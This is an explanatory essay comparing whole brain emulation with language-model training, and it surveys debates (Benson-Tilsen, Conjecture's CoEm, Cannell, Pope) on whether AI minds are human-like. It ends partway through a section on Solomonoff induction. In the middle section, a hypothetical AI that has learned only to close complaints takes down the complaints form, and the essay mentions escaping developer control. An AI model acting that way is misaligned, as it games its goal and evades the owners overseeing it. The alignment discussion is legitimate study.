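# Will machine learning produce human-like minds, uploads, or minds unlike ours?

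## Uploads, trained networks and three kinds of human-likeness

An upload is a computer process that preserves the mental organisation of a particular person. Nobody has made one yet, but engineers have made language models, which are neural networks trained to predict the next piece of text. These models converse fluently in many languages, write software and answer graduate-level science questions. Researchers and philosophers disagree about whether this kind of machine learning is heading towards minds like ours, something close to uploads, or minds that write like humans but work quite differently.

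The answer determines whether people can apply their everyday understanding of one another to AI. Someone who has read a book can usually tell you so. Tech Policy Press' *Anthropomorphism Is Breaking Our Ability to Judge AI* explains why a chatbot is different. On the prevailing account, which some researchers now question, developers train a model on text and then discard the text. Google's Gemini would therefore be no more reliable about whether a book was in its own training data than about whether it was in ChatGPT's.

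Even technical experts attribute human traits to technology automatically and unconsciously, according to Ibrahim and Cheng (2025) in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*. They found human-centred vocabulary spreading through a decade of computer science articles. Seeing human traits that an AI lacks has practical consequences, and so does ignoring traits it has. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) write in *The Persona Selection Model* that the right way to make an AI assistant useful and safe will differ a good deal depending on whether developers are dealing with inflexible computer programs, aliens or digital humans.

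### Copying a brain

The most developed proposal for making an upload is whole brain emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008) describes it as scanning a particular brain in detail and building a software model of its structure that is faithful enough to behave in essentially the same way as the original. Chalmers's *Mind Uploading* (2014) distinguishes several versions of uploading. In destructive uploading, technicians freeze the brain, analyse it layer by layer and load the record of its neurons and connections into a computer. In gradual uploading, tiny devices learn to imitate neurons one at a time and then replace them. Non-destructive uploading would need a scanner far finer than any that exists. Uploading a human brain is still theoretical, and the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts success a few decades away.

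Chalmers calls a perfect upload a "functional isomorph" of the brain. Each neuron in the original has a corresponding computational element with the same inputs and outputs, and these elements pass signals to one another as the neurons did. Chalmers asks separately whether such an upload would be conscious and whether it would be the same person.

What separates an emulation from a mere imitation is the inside. Sandberg and Bostrom give a strict definition. Suppose a system has an internal state $x$, which changes from moment to moment by a rule $f$ and produces outputs by a rule $g$:

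$$x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), \qquad O(t) = g(x(t))$$

Here $I$ is the input and $O$ the output. A second system, with its own rules $F$ and $G$, simulates the first if it gives the same outputs for the same inputs, within some tolerance. It emulates the first only if $F$ is also the same rule as $f$, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states. Brains are noisy and probably chaotic, so no copy could track its original for long. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore require only that the copy stay within the range of behaviour expected of the original under the same noise.

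They also define levels of success. A "species generic" emulation would show the full range of human behaviour and learning without reproducing a particular person. An "individual" emulation would keep most of the memories and skills of the person whose brain was scanned. Only an individual emulation is an upload, so a machine could have a thoroughly human mind without being an upload.

### Training a network

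Machine learning starts from behaviour instead of structure. A neural network consists of many simple units arranged in layers, called neurons after the cells that loosely inspired them. Each connection between units has a strength, called a weight. As the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains, when the output is wrong, a training algorithm adjusts the weights to make it less wrong, and over many examples the network learns useful patterns without anyone writing its rules by hand.

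For a language model the basic exercise is next-word prediction. Given "The capital of France is", the network assigns a probability to every word or word fragment (a "token") that might follow, and training raises the probability of the one that actually did. Pre-training, the first stage, repeats this over a very large body of mostly human text. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) gives the quantity that pre-training maximises:

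$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_{\theta}(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $x$ for a text of $T$ tokens drawn from the collection $D$, and $x_{<t}$ for the tokens before token $t$. If the network gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9, that token's score is about −0.1; if it gives 0.01, the score is about −4.6. No term in the formula describes the brains of the people who wrote the text.

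Predicting text can still require sophisticated modelling. Marks and colleagues describe a story in which Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. A pre-trained model continued the story with David facing a dilemma and writing a lukewarm reference. They argue that a network has to model what each character believes and wants to produce that ending.

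A network that has only been pre-trained is awkward to talk to, because the text that plausibly follows a question is often another question, as on an exam paper. Post-training then turns the network into an assistant or agent. It commonly begins with curated dialogues in which, for example, a user asks for a poem in Spanish and the assistant supplies one. The network learns to predict such replies. At this stage the method is still next-word prediction, on a smaller and more selective body of text.

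Reinforcement learning, which usually comes next, strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward, whether or not a person would behave that way. Sometimes the reward depends on human preferences. People compare answers, a second network learns to score answers as those people would, and the language model learns to produce answers that score well. In other cases a computer can check the result. Given a hard algebra problem, the model makes many attempts, and training strengthens those that end in the correct answer, even if the working is strange. This stage has grown in importance, since the *International AI Safety Report* found that recent gains in ability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, and less from model size. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) points out that no one involved in post-training examines the model's internal states.

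Another technique, distillation, trains one network to reproduce another's outputs. Some researchers have used it to pass on strong abilities with as few as 1,000 examples from a leading model.

Neither brain emulation nor training requires its builders to understand how a mind works. Emulation needs an inventory of parts and the rules by which they interact, while training needs examples and a way of adjusting weights. But the resulting systems can differ sharply even when their outputs agree. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical language model trained on somebody's diary. The model might reproduce the diarist's style and opinions convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would most likely make one up. An emulation of the diarist's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was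 none.

### Representations and directions

Researchers can compare the inside of a network with the inside of a person by comparing their representations. A representation is the pattern of activity with which a network or brain encodes an input. In a network, the pattern is a list of numbers, one for each neuron in a layer, measuring how strongly that neuron responds.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) note in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that a typical neuron takes part in many unrelated functions, probably in part because models represent more concepts than they have neurons. Most neurons therefore don't stand for a single concept, and concepts show up as patterns spread over many neurons. In a layer with only three neurons, the activity would be three numbers, which fix a point in ordinary space. A concept such as "rabbit" can be a direction in that space, and the further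 the point lies along it, the more strongly the concept is present. The same geometry applies to real layers, which have thousands of neurons.

Researchers can test the idea by steering, which means adding a chosen pattern to a network's activity to see how its behaviour changes. If $h$ is the current activity and $v$ the direction for a concept, they replace $h$ with $h + \alpha v$. A positive $\alpha$ strengthens the concept and a negative one suppresses it. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports a steering experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. The model was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and its second line normally ended in "rabbit". When the researchers subtracted the "rabbit" pattern before the second line began, the model wrote a different line, ending in "habit". When they added the "green"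 pattern, the line ended in "green" and no longer rhymed.

So the pattern helped produce the line. But Lindsey and colleagues study the network through a simplified stand-in, and they report satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Some concepts also need more than one direction. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized language models arrange numbers along a helix, which takes several directions to describe.

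### Three kinds of likeness

A person, a pocket calculator and a language model will all give 95 as the sum of 36 and 59. How human-like this makes the two machines depends on what we compare.

**Behavioural likeness** means producing the outputs a person would produce. On this one sum, the person, Claude 3.5 Haiku and the calculator all give the same answer. Over a thousand sums, the person will make occasional mistakes and the calculator will not, so the calculator's accuracy makes it less like a person. A person asked how they got the answer may describe adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave the same explanation, but the calculator cannot answer the question. Behavioural likeness is therefore greater the wider the range of situations in which the match holds. Sandberg and Bostrom describe a test near the top of this range, in which people who know someone well cannot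 tell that person's replies from the emulation's.

**Conceptual likeness** means grouping and relating things internally as people do. People think of 95 as next to 96 and just short of 100, but also as a fine exam mark and a great age. A calculator has codes for 9 and 5 but nothing that connects them with exams or ages. A language model has been trained on text that uses 95 in all these ways, but it is an open question how closely the connections it has learned resemble ours.

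That resemblance can be measured, at least roughly. Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, asked 77 models which of two things was more similar to a third, using 128 everyday objects such as a lion, a banjo and a car. From 35,000 such choices per model they built a map on which similar objects lie close together. They then rotated, shifted and rescaled each map to fit a human one, which earlier researchers had derived from the judgements of 12,340 people. The score is

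$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{mismatch left after fitting}}{\text{total variation in the human map}}$$

and a perfect match scores 1. Models that had received post-training on instructions scored higher on average than those that had not. Conceptual likeness, on this measure, is plainly a matter of degree. One reservation is that the maps come from the models' answers and not from their activity, so they are inferences about the inside drawn from behaviour.

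**Process likeness** means reaching outputs by the same kinds of mental operations as people. A typical calculator does surprisingly well on this measure, because it stores each decimal digit separately and adds column by column from the right, carrying the 1, much as children learn to do on paper. Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of its addition described carrying, but the model combined a rough estimate of the total with a separate calculation of the last digit. Plenty of adults don't carry either, and would add 36 and 59 by adding 60 to 36 and taking away 1. A claim of process likeness therefore has to specify whose process, and at what level of detail. According to a 2023 essay in Prospect, a British magazine, a modern laptop can be made to function exactly like a 1980s Atari although the two run entirely different software. Yet if the laptop does this by stepping through the Atari's instructions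 one by one, the two are alike at the level of instructions but not of circuits.

Other systems could also have one kind of human-likeness without another. A calculator with a broken display still carries the 1, so it has the human-like process without the behaviour. A network could arrange numbers internally just as people do but print nonsense because its output connections were scrambled, so it would have human-like concepts without the behaviour. A successful upload would have all three kinds of likeness, and would match one particular person, down to that person's habitual mistakes in arithmetic. For any other system, likeness of one kind is at best indirect evidence of the others. A transcript of a conversation, for example, shows behavioural likeness directly, but likeness in concepts and process has to be established by other means.

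### Four views

Four views of where machine learning leads divide the debate:

- An AI that people can understand by intuition must be close to an upload.
- Machine learning is already producing human-like minds, because it learns from human output.
- Machine learning is producing minds unlike ours, which sound human and work in quite different ways.
- A language model is a non-human network that enacts human-like characters, such as the helpful assistant a user talks to, and the likeness belongs to the character and not to the network.

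## The claim that an AI we can understand by intuition must be close to an upload

People rarely need a theory to understand one another. If a colleague stands at the front door patting their pockets, you know they are looking for their keys, because you would do the same. One argument in AI safety holds that this everyday skill would work on an AI only if the AI's mind worked much like ours. Taken a step further, the argument implies that such an AI would be close to an upload. It runs as follows:

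1. People understand one another by using their own minds as a model.
2. A thought gets its meaning from the rest of the mind it belongs to, so this method works only where both minds supply a similar background.
3. In people, that background comes from the same machinery that gives them their general abilities.
4. An AI open to intuitive understanding must therefore share most of that machinery.
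5. A mind that shares most of that machinery is close to an upload.

In 2023, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who writes about AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want), made the fullest case for the first four steps in an argument he calls the anthropomorphic AI dilemma. For the fourth step, he argues the equivalent claim that an AI without this machinery would be hard for people to understand. He does not describe a human-like AI as an upload, so the fifth step needs other support.

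### Gemini modeling

The argument starts from an idea in *Gemini modeling* (2022), which Benson-Tilsen had published a year earlier under his username, tsvibt. In its example, Alice usually eats Cheerios for breakfast. One morning she comes downstairs and doesn't fetch a bowl. Then she notices green bananas on the counter, and goes to get a bowl, milk and the Cheerios. Most readers can work out that she thought the cereal had run out, realised from the unripe bananas that Bob had been shopping, and concluded that there would be a new box.

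Benson-Tilsen uses "gemini modeling", from the Latin for twins, to mean understanding a thing by having another instance of it in oneself. For example, we explain Alice's behaviour using the thought "there are Cheerios in the cupboard", which has much the same implications in our minds as in hers. When we predict where a felled tree will land, by contrast, we can represent the tree's weight and shape, but nothing in our heads does what the weight does in the tree. Gemini modeling is not quite the same as empathy, since you can do an impression of a silly friend by making yourself sillier, without sharing any particular belief of theirs.

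A twin is useful because it lets you draw new conclusions without new observations. Once you know what Alice believes, you can work out that an empty cupboard would surprise her, and that you could change what she eats for breakfast by lying to her. To learn something new about the tree, you generally have to observe it again.

But a twin needs the right surroundings. Benson-Tilsen compares a human gene spliced into a mouse embryo with the same stretch of DNA in a laboratory copying machine. The gene can interact with other genes and produce its protein in the embryo, but not in the machine. Similarly, a belief needs a mind that draws inferences and acts on them. An automated theorem prover is hard to classify because it can trace what a proposition implies but has no desires that the proposition could help it satisfy. A language model is even harder to classify because it also connects "there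 are Cheerios in the cupboard" with shopping and breakfast.

People can also feel that they understand a mind that has no counterpart in their own. Assuming that an alien mind feels fear is plainly projection. Benson-Tilsen warns of a subtler version, assuming that it plans as we do, by sketching a promising outline and then refining it. He thinks this guess has better support than the one about fear, but that people who have only known human minds still overestimate how universal such traits are. *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, from the If Anyone Builds It website that accompanies a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, describes a more obvious mistake. Someone decides that AI must be cold and unfeeling, like a lawnmower, and then expects it to be disgusted by messy human emotions. So feeling that we understand a mind is a poor guide to whether we do. For example, Claude 3.5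 Haiku's account of carrying the 1 sounded perfectly natural, although the model had added the numbers another way.

### Why familiarity with behaviour is not enough

Benson-Tilsen calls the machinery behind human abilities "dark matter", because most of it is not yet understood. He doesn't list its parts, but he excludes getting angry, growing old and being slow at arithmetic. These traits are neither necessary nor sufficient for an AI to think as people do. That depends on a deep form of process likeness, in the operations that generate human abilities.

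This vagueness makes the argument hard to test. Rao complains in *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism* that people discuss AI minds in terms so ill-defined that their sentences are readable but meaningless. Benson-Tilsen's "generators" are open to the same complaint, since he identifies them only by what they produce. Still, people often have good reason to believe in a common cause before they can describe it. For example, farmers bred animals for inherited traits long before anyone knew what a gene was.

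Benson-Tilsen uses the context-shift argument to answer the objection that people could get to know an alien mind by watching it. Watching a system from outside gives the observer familiarity with its behaviour and some tentative generalisations, which tend to be shallow. These may work well until the system begins to apply its abilities in a qualitatively new way. Then the old regularities stop holding, and small errors in the observer's understanding grow. Conflicts within the system that had never mattered also get settled, in ways the observer cannot predict.

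Suppose an AI has handled a shop's complaints for a year and has always given refunds promptly. The owner concludes that it cares about customers, but it may have learned only to close complaints as quickly as possible. Either would explain the refunds. If the owner then puts the AI in charge of the whole business, an AI that cares about customers will improve the products, while one that has learned only to close complaints may take down the complaints form.

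Benson-Tilsen allows that familiarity can be enough if the context never changes, or if the observer has the same underlying machinery as the system and can follow it into a new context by imagining being there. A shop owner can do this, to some extent, for a human manager, though it can fail, as when a friend changes after a promotion. But an AI powerful enough to matter will probably go through many changes of context, and if it also lacks our machinery, neither condition holds.

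People could instead study the AI's internals until they understood them explicitly. Benson-Tilsen expects this to be harder for an alien mind than for a human one, because investigators can examine an alien mind's parts, history, inputs and outputs but cannot run it in their own heads. But they can read and change every number in a neural network, which nobody can do with a brain. The tracing methods of Lindsey and colleagues work on only a minority of prompts and are far from able to predict a mind in unfamiliar circumstances. Benson-Tilsen's argument does not show that such methods cannot improve, however.

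### Dogs, firms and chess programs

We already predict many things that don't work the way we do. A dog owner knows that picking up the leash will bring the dog to the door. Passengers expect an airline to raise its fares when fuel gets more expensive. Anyone who knows the rules of chess expects a good chess program to capture an undefended queen.

Dogs and firms are weaker counterexamples than they seem. Dogs get hungry, frightened and attached to their companions, so their owners share at least some of what moves them. People run airlines, and a passenger can imagine being in charge of one. The chess program is a clearer counterexample. *Won't AIs inevitably be cold and logical*, from If Anyone Builds It, points out that IBM's Deep Blue, which beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did not think as he did. Spectators could still predict that its moves would be strong, because they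 knew its programmers had built it to win, even though they could not have predicted each move without being able to play as well themselves.

So we can make useful predictions about a system that doesn't share our machinery. But the rules of chess don't change between games, and Deep Blue could only select chess moves. Benson-Tilsen accepts that familiarity is enough in an unchanging context like this. Deep Blue's programmers also wrote its goal into the software, whereas developers have to infer what goals a network has acquired in training.

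Benson-Tilsen's own exception threatens the argument more. In law, negotiation, proof and coordination, shared standards constrain behaviour whatever kind of mind produces it. A reader can verify a proof step by step without understanding the mind of the person or machine that found it. A trader who wants repeat business has reason to deliver the goods, whatever their other goals. *Gemini modeling* suggests that such cases are easier because people are more likely to have a twin of something if very different minds tend to converge on it.

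However, Benson-Tilsen doubts that standards alone would be enough for a mind that keeps growing. A proof shows that a theorem is true, but not why the AI chose to prove it or what it will do with the result. People can rely on a contract to predict a trader's behaviour only while breaking it would leave the trader worse off than keeping it. People could therefore get a lot of reliable work out of an alien AI, particularly work they can check, and still have little idea what it would do with more freedom.

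### The anthropomorphic AI dilemma

Benson-Tilsen applies this to a future AI that can do almost any task at least as well as a person competent at it. He argues that such an AI would cause problems whether or not it works like us.

If the AI works as people do, he expects its abilities to grow very fast, because a human-like mind in a computer would be easy to scale up. One reason is that ideas combine. Among $n$ ideas, the number of possible pairs is

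$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

so 1,000 ideas make 499,500 pairs and 2,000 make 1,999,000. If a fixed share of pairs were useful, doubling the ideas that a mind could hold would roughly quadruple its useful combinations. Software minds could also copy a productive habit of thought ten thousand times over. And they could learn from experience that takes longer than a human life to gather. A scientist who bets a career on one line of research gets a single result, rather late to act on it.

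These are reasons to expect faster progress, but they don't establish how much faster. The share of useful pairs may fall once a mind has found the obvious ones, and many ideas still need slow experiments in the physical world. Benson-Tilsen says only that such network effects might be very powerful.

An AI that does not work as people do is hard to align. Its developers may find a pattern in the network that looks like the goal of helping people, but the pattern's effects depend on the rest of the AI's mind. Because their own minds work differently, the developers cannot simply put themselves in the AI's place, so they cannot easily tell what it would do to pursue that goal.

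A human-like AI might not stay human-like for long. *A world of competing human emulations* describes a hypothetical organisation that employs only faithful uploads and a rival that builds custom minds. The rival's minds can hold a million items in working memory, compared with about seven for people, and can split into several personas and merge again. To keep up, the first organisation would be under pressure to alter its uploads in similar ways. The altered uploads could end up both very powerful and hard to understand.

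*How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* questions whether an unfamiliar mind has to be so dangerous. It argues that an AI most needs to reject opportunities for rogue behaviour, such as escaping its developers' control. The AI's reasons could involve concepts quite unlike ours, provided it behaves safely on the dangerous inputs it actually meets. This requires much less than fully understanding the AI's goals. But developers would still need reason to think the AI will keep refusing in situations they haven't tested, which is where Benson-Tilsen says familiarity fails. Whether they can have it depends largely on how much those situations differ from the tested ones, and on whether developers can introduce changes gradually enough to check.

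### Human-like does not mean a copy of someone

Even if Benson-Tilsen is right, it doesn't follow that an AI we can understand must be close to an upload. An upload is a copy of one particular person. Two strangers share the machinery of human thought and can understand each other fairly well, yet neither is a copy of the other. An AI could be human-like in the same general way without being a copy of anyone, like the "species generic" emulation that Sandberg and Bostrom describe.

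"Close to an upload" can be read more loosely to mean only that the AI is human-like. That reading is reasonable, since human minds may occupy a small part of the range of possible minds, and any AI in that part would be close to uploads.

Sharing the machinery of human ability may not be enough to make an AI intuitively understandable. According to *Foom & Doom 2*, future AI will use some of the same algorithmic tricks as human brains, but it won't be a brain emulation and won't necessarily have human drives. A person might follow such a system's reasoning but misjudge its goals if it didn't want things like company or approval. An upload would have an advantage because it would keep human drives, but any other AI with those drives would have the same advantage.

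Brain-like systems of this kind may also arrive before uploads. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* points out that researchers have to reach partial understandings of the brain before they can emulate one. Some of those might be enough to build a human-like AI but not to copy a particular person.

The explicit case for uploads is about alignment, not intuition. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* defines "weak upload necessity" as the claim that it is very hard in practice to build an AI that is smarter than a person and aligned with them unless it has an emulation of that person at its core. "Strong upload necessity" is the claim that perfect alignment is impossible without such an emulation. The argument is that a person's values may be nearly as complex as their whole mind, so the only exact way to work out what they would want is to run the mind. An AI that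 learned a person's preferences by watching them would need an ever more detailed model of them, until the model amounted to an upload.

A critic in the comments replied that this depends on a disputed view of ethics. If there are facts about the right way to turn muddled feelings into definite preferences, an AI could apply them without running anyone's mind. Friendship is another difficulty, because friends understand and care about each other without simulating each other in anywhere near the detail of an emulation. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* nevertheless counts friendship as support, on the grounds that close friends' simulations of each other are detailed.

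Upload necessity concerns how well an AI has to understand us, while the claim about intuition concerns how well we can understand the AI. An AI might contain an excellent model of its owner, as a novelist has a model of a character, even if the owner can't understand the AI at all.

### Cognitive Emulation

In February 2023 the AI company Conjecture proposed deliberately building human-like reasoning without copying a brain, a plan it called Cognitive Emulation, or CoEm. A CoEm that played chess well, for example, would do so for the same reasons as a good human player. The emulation was to be "logical" rather than physical, so a step of reasoning could run on a neural network or on ordinary code, as long as it produced what a human mind would logically produce and nothing unaccounted for happened in the background.

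Conjecture used the word "Magic" for any computation that works without anyone knowing how. Its engineers would use as little Magic as possible and keep track of where it was, an approach modeled on Rust, a programming language in which programmers must explicitly mark any code that lacks the usual guarantees about memory. A CoEm was supposed to be understandable in itself, whereas an upload would be full of Magic. People might trust an upload because they trusted the copying process, but its insides would be as obscure as a brain's.

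The company also proposed a test in which replacing an organisation's people with CoEms should leave its behaviour much the same. Conjecture claimed only that societies have long experience of minds with human abilities and human ways of failing, not that people are inherently safe. Yet it expected to leave most emotions, values and desires out of CoEms. That is hard to reconcile with the test, because organisations rely on employees who feel embarrassed by shoddy work and worry about losing their jobs.

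In the comments, a keen amateur chess player wrote that they look only a few moves ahead and rely mostly on an opaque intuition built from puzzles and past games. They saw the same kind of intuition in AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. If human chess depends on intuition that nobody can explain, a machine that plays well for human reasons will contain plenty of Magic. Conjecture accepted that much human intuition currently counts as Magic, so its aim of building something human-like conflicts with its aim of building something transparent.

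Another reader asked what the systems would be for, since a single CoEm running at human speed could do little that a new employee could not, and a thousand of them running a thousand times faster would no longer be within the human range. Connor Leahy, who led Conjecture, conceded much the same in an interview that year. He expected that someone could make a CoEm superhumanly intelligent just by changing some variables, and said it would then no longer be safe. Benson-Tilsen's worry about human-like minds thus applies to this practical proposal.

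Many readers doubted that Conjecture could build a CoEm. The company withheld most technical details to avoid helping competitors, and one commenter said the result read like a wish rather than a research agenda. Another compared it to attempts to build AI before deep learning, which had worked poorly until researchers resorted to Magic. A third, who liked the idea, guessed it would take 10 to 15 years, while conventional machine learning might become catastrophically dangerous in about five. Conjecture itself had called its route the slower one. The leading developers did not follow it, and their models in late 2026 are still large networks that learn their own methods during training.

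## The case that machine learning produces human-like minds

Conjecture assumed that engineers would have to build human-like reasoning on purpose. Others think that ordinary machine learning already produces it, because networks learn from what people have written and said. The idea that machines could inherit human minds through human culture is older than language models.

### Moravec's mind children

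In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted that intelligent machines would take over human culture and carry it on without us. In *The Universal Robot* (1991), he called fully intelligent robots "the children of our minds" because they would inherit our culture without our biology. People inherit some information through DNA and some through culture, which passes between minds by example, language and books. Moravec judged that the cultural inheritance already contained far more information than the biological one. He expected these robots to learn our skills, share our goals and take on our values.

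*Mind Children* predicts robots that match people in thought and action, "however inhuman" the details of their bodies and minds. Moravec therefore expected robots to behave like people and share their values, but not necessarily to think by the same processes.

He also distinguished mind children from uploads, which he presented as a way for individuals to avoid being left behind. In his story, a robot surgeon simulates a patient's brain one layer at a time, checks each simulation against the living tissue and then removes the tissue. The patient wakes up in a computer, starts to run 10,000 times faster and reduces their own capacity for boredom. Eventually the patient's friends complain that they are talking to something more like a machine than a person.

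Moravec was wrong about the route. In his 1998 preface to a later book, he still expected robots to progress from the spatial sense of a lizard to the adaptability of a mouse, the imagination of a monkey and finally human reasoning. In 1991 he had listed neural networks among the previous decade's fads, which he said produced simple demonstrations and then got stuck on real problems. Language models learned to write essays without first learning to pick up a cup. But they fit his idea of cultural inheritance better than his robots did, because they learn mostly from human writing.

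In *Why "Everyone Dies" Gets AGI All Wrong*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel argues that developers will start from some version of human values and build AI to serve at least some people. He is responding to a common argument for pessimism, that a mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not care about people. Goertzel agrees with that claim, but points out that picking a mind at random would be bizarre and difficult. If developers do as he expects, the kinds of minds that training can produce matter more than how many strange minds are possible.

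### Brains as general learners

Jacob Cannell, an engineer who writes about neuroscience and AI, has argued since 2015 that training tends to produce minds like ours. Cannell's *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (2015) contrasts two accounts of the brain. According to the evolved modularity hypothesis, evolution gave people a large collection of specialised mental programs, such as those for recognising faces, choosing mates and avoiding predators. If so, an AI would be unlikely to end up with the same collection. Cannell favours the universal learning hypothesis, according to which babies start with a learning algorithm, a reward system, a rough layout for the brain and a few simple circuits, and learn everything else.

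Much of his evidence comes from brains that receive unusual inputs. In an experiment published in 2000, researchers rerouted the nerves from ferrets' eyes to the part of the brain that normally handles sound. That region developed the feature detectors typical of the visual cortex and began to work as a visual cortex, though less well than a normal one. Similarly, some blind people who find their way by making clicks and listening to the echoes process these sounds mainly in the part of the brain that normally handles vision.

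Cannell also argues that genes hold too little information to specify an adult mind. A genome can specify every connection in a brain of a thousand neurons or fewer. But one visual area of the human cortex has about 200 million neurons, so the genes can specify only a general plan for growing it, and the details have to come from experience.

If this is right, what a learner becomes depends mostly on its data. The same general learner could become a vision system if trained on images or a speech recogniser if trained on speech. Cannell concluded that a general learner raised in the human world, in something like a human body, would develop something like a human mind. Since developers would build AI from learning algorithms like ours and train it on similar data, it could develop a human-like mind by default.

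One reader objected that the same brain regions do the same jobs in almost everyone, and that damage to a particular region can leave a person permanently unable to recognise faces. Cannell replied that brain damage would destroy a learned skill just as it would an innate one. He considered the rewiring experiments decisive, at least for the cortex.

The reader also pointed out that people learn from much less data than networks do, which suggests that they have more built in. Cannell's later figures make the gap plain. He estimates that a person thinks at about 10 tokens a second, which over 30 years comes to

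$$10 \times (3.15 \times 10^{7}) \times 30 \approx 10^{10} \text{ tokens}$$

where the middle figure is the number of seconds in a year. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, may have trained on a thousand times as much. Cannell explains this as a choice about how to spend computation. Developers can train a network the size of a brain for one lifetime, or spend about the same on a network a hundredth of the size and train it for far longer. He accepts that the results differ. GPT-4 knew far more than any one person, but seemed to lack a human expert's ability to reason about unfamiliar problems.

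Cannell estimates that 99.999 per cent of the information in an adult mind comes from culture, but the innate remainder can still have a large influence. The instructions for hunger or the need for company may be short, yet they affect what a child pays attention to for years. Cannell counts the reward system among the innate parts, and an AI with a different reward system could learn from the same world and come to want different things.

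### Language models as distillations

Cannell's *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023) makes a more direct argument, based on language models. It answers Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that two AI designs might be less similar to each other than a person is to a petunia. With enough examples of a neural network's inputs and outputs, you can copy it without seeing its weights by training a new network to produce the same outputs. This is called distillation. Cannell says that developers have done this to human brains, using the internet as a record of their outputs. A language model is therefore a partial distillation of human minds, and the number of other minds that might exist is irrelevant.

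Cannell thinks that people form their minds in much the same way. Children never see inside their parents' heads, but they pick up their parents' ideas by listening. When someone objected that most thoughts never get put into words, he answered that this does not stop people from learning through language. However, a child has a human brain and body, and so can fill in much of what words leave out. If a father says he is tired, his daughter knows what tiredness feels like. Cannell's comparison does not settle how much a network can recover of the mind behind a text, which is partly a mathematical question.

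Cannell also cites the models' behaviour. They could write poems and code but struggled to multiply large numbers, and they responded to flattery and to priming, in which an earlier cue influences a later answer. Cannell says his view predicted such quirks well in advance, whereas many people had expected AI to be coldly rational. The quirks are evidence that the models resembled people in behaviour, but some of this evidence can disappear, because a model that later learns to multiply without mistakes becomes less like a person in that respect.

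Cannell's second reason for expecting human-like minds does not depend on human data. He argues that physics allows only a few efficient ways to build a learner, so evolution and engineers should arrive at similar ones. If efficiency alone were enough to produce the likeness, even an AI that had never seen a human sentence would think somewhat as we do. But if the likeness comes mostly from distillation, it depends on developers continuing to train on human output.

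Cannell defended both ideas in an online discussion of *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works. One participant asked whether aliens who could build an industrial civilisation would be more alien than language models. Cannell said they would, because the models learn from human thought. The participant then imagined bringing alien children to Earth and raising them on television, the internet and video games. Cannell expected them to become mostly "earthlings in alien bodies" if their brains were about the size of ours and had evolved in a roughly similar way. The participant drew the opposite conclusion from the example, arguing that whatever makes language models resemble us should make those children resemble us even more.

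### Prediction first, then reward

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, puts more weight on how the learning is done. His *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023) responds to a podcast in which Yudkowsky pictured possible minds as a giant sphere, with all of humanity in one tiny corner. Pope thinks this picture is misleading because the minds anyone could build occupy very little of the sphere, like thin, tangled strands with vast empty gaps between them.

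According to Pope, the brain learns mostly by prediction, with a relatively small amount of reinforcement learning to direct what it has learned. A toddler reaching for a cup constantly finds out whether her hand goes where she expected, but she only occasionally gets a drink or a scolding. Language models get a similar mixture from pre-training and the reinforcement learning that follows. Their developers kept this mixture because it worked best on language, not because they were trying to copy the brain. Pope takes this as a sign that few methods work well, and that evolution and engineers both found one of them.

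Pope then argues that the choice of data narrows the range of possible minds further. Most of the data for powerful AI comes from human text, which should make the resulting minds more human-like than the learning method alone would. He also cites experiments suggesting that similar training leads to similar networks. In one, researchers trained an image classifier by adjusting only 40 numbers, although the network had nearly 30 million. But these results concern how similar networks are to one another, and similar networks could still be unlike people.

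Evolution and engineering were also not wholly independent searches, since the brain inspired neural networks. Reinforcement learning now accounts for more of what leading models can do than it did when Pope wrote, so their resemblance to a brain that learns mainly by prediction may be weaker.

Pope was more cautious in the discussion of the MIRI essay. He expected that a full review of whether brains and networks share the same learning tendencies would find evidence on both sides and slightly or moderately favor the view that they do. He thought that no extreme position was justified and that the implications for alignment were unclear. Cannell, in the same discussion, called language models "extremely human, not alien at all".

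### The Solomonoff objection

Cannell argued that language models and brains learn very similar internal models because they learn from basically the same data, have similar training objectives, and both approximate Bayesian inference, the mathematically ideal way of updating beliefs on evidence. A critic replied that this argument proves too much, because it would also apply to Solomonoff induction.

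Solomonoff induction is an idealised method of prediction that considers every possible computer program. It discards the programs whose output does not match the data so far and gives the shorter ones that remain more weight. For a string of data $x$, the total weight is

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,\text{output of } p \text{ begins with } x} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

where $\ell(p)$ is the length of program $p$ in bits. The probability that the next bit is 1 is $M(x1)/M(x)$, where $x1$ means $x$ followed by a 1. Suppose, for simplicity, that only two programs fit the data. One is 10 bits long and predicts a 1, and the other is 13 bits long and predicts a 0. The shorter program gets $2^3 = 8$ times the weight, so the probability of a 1 is 8/9, or about 0.89.

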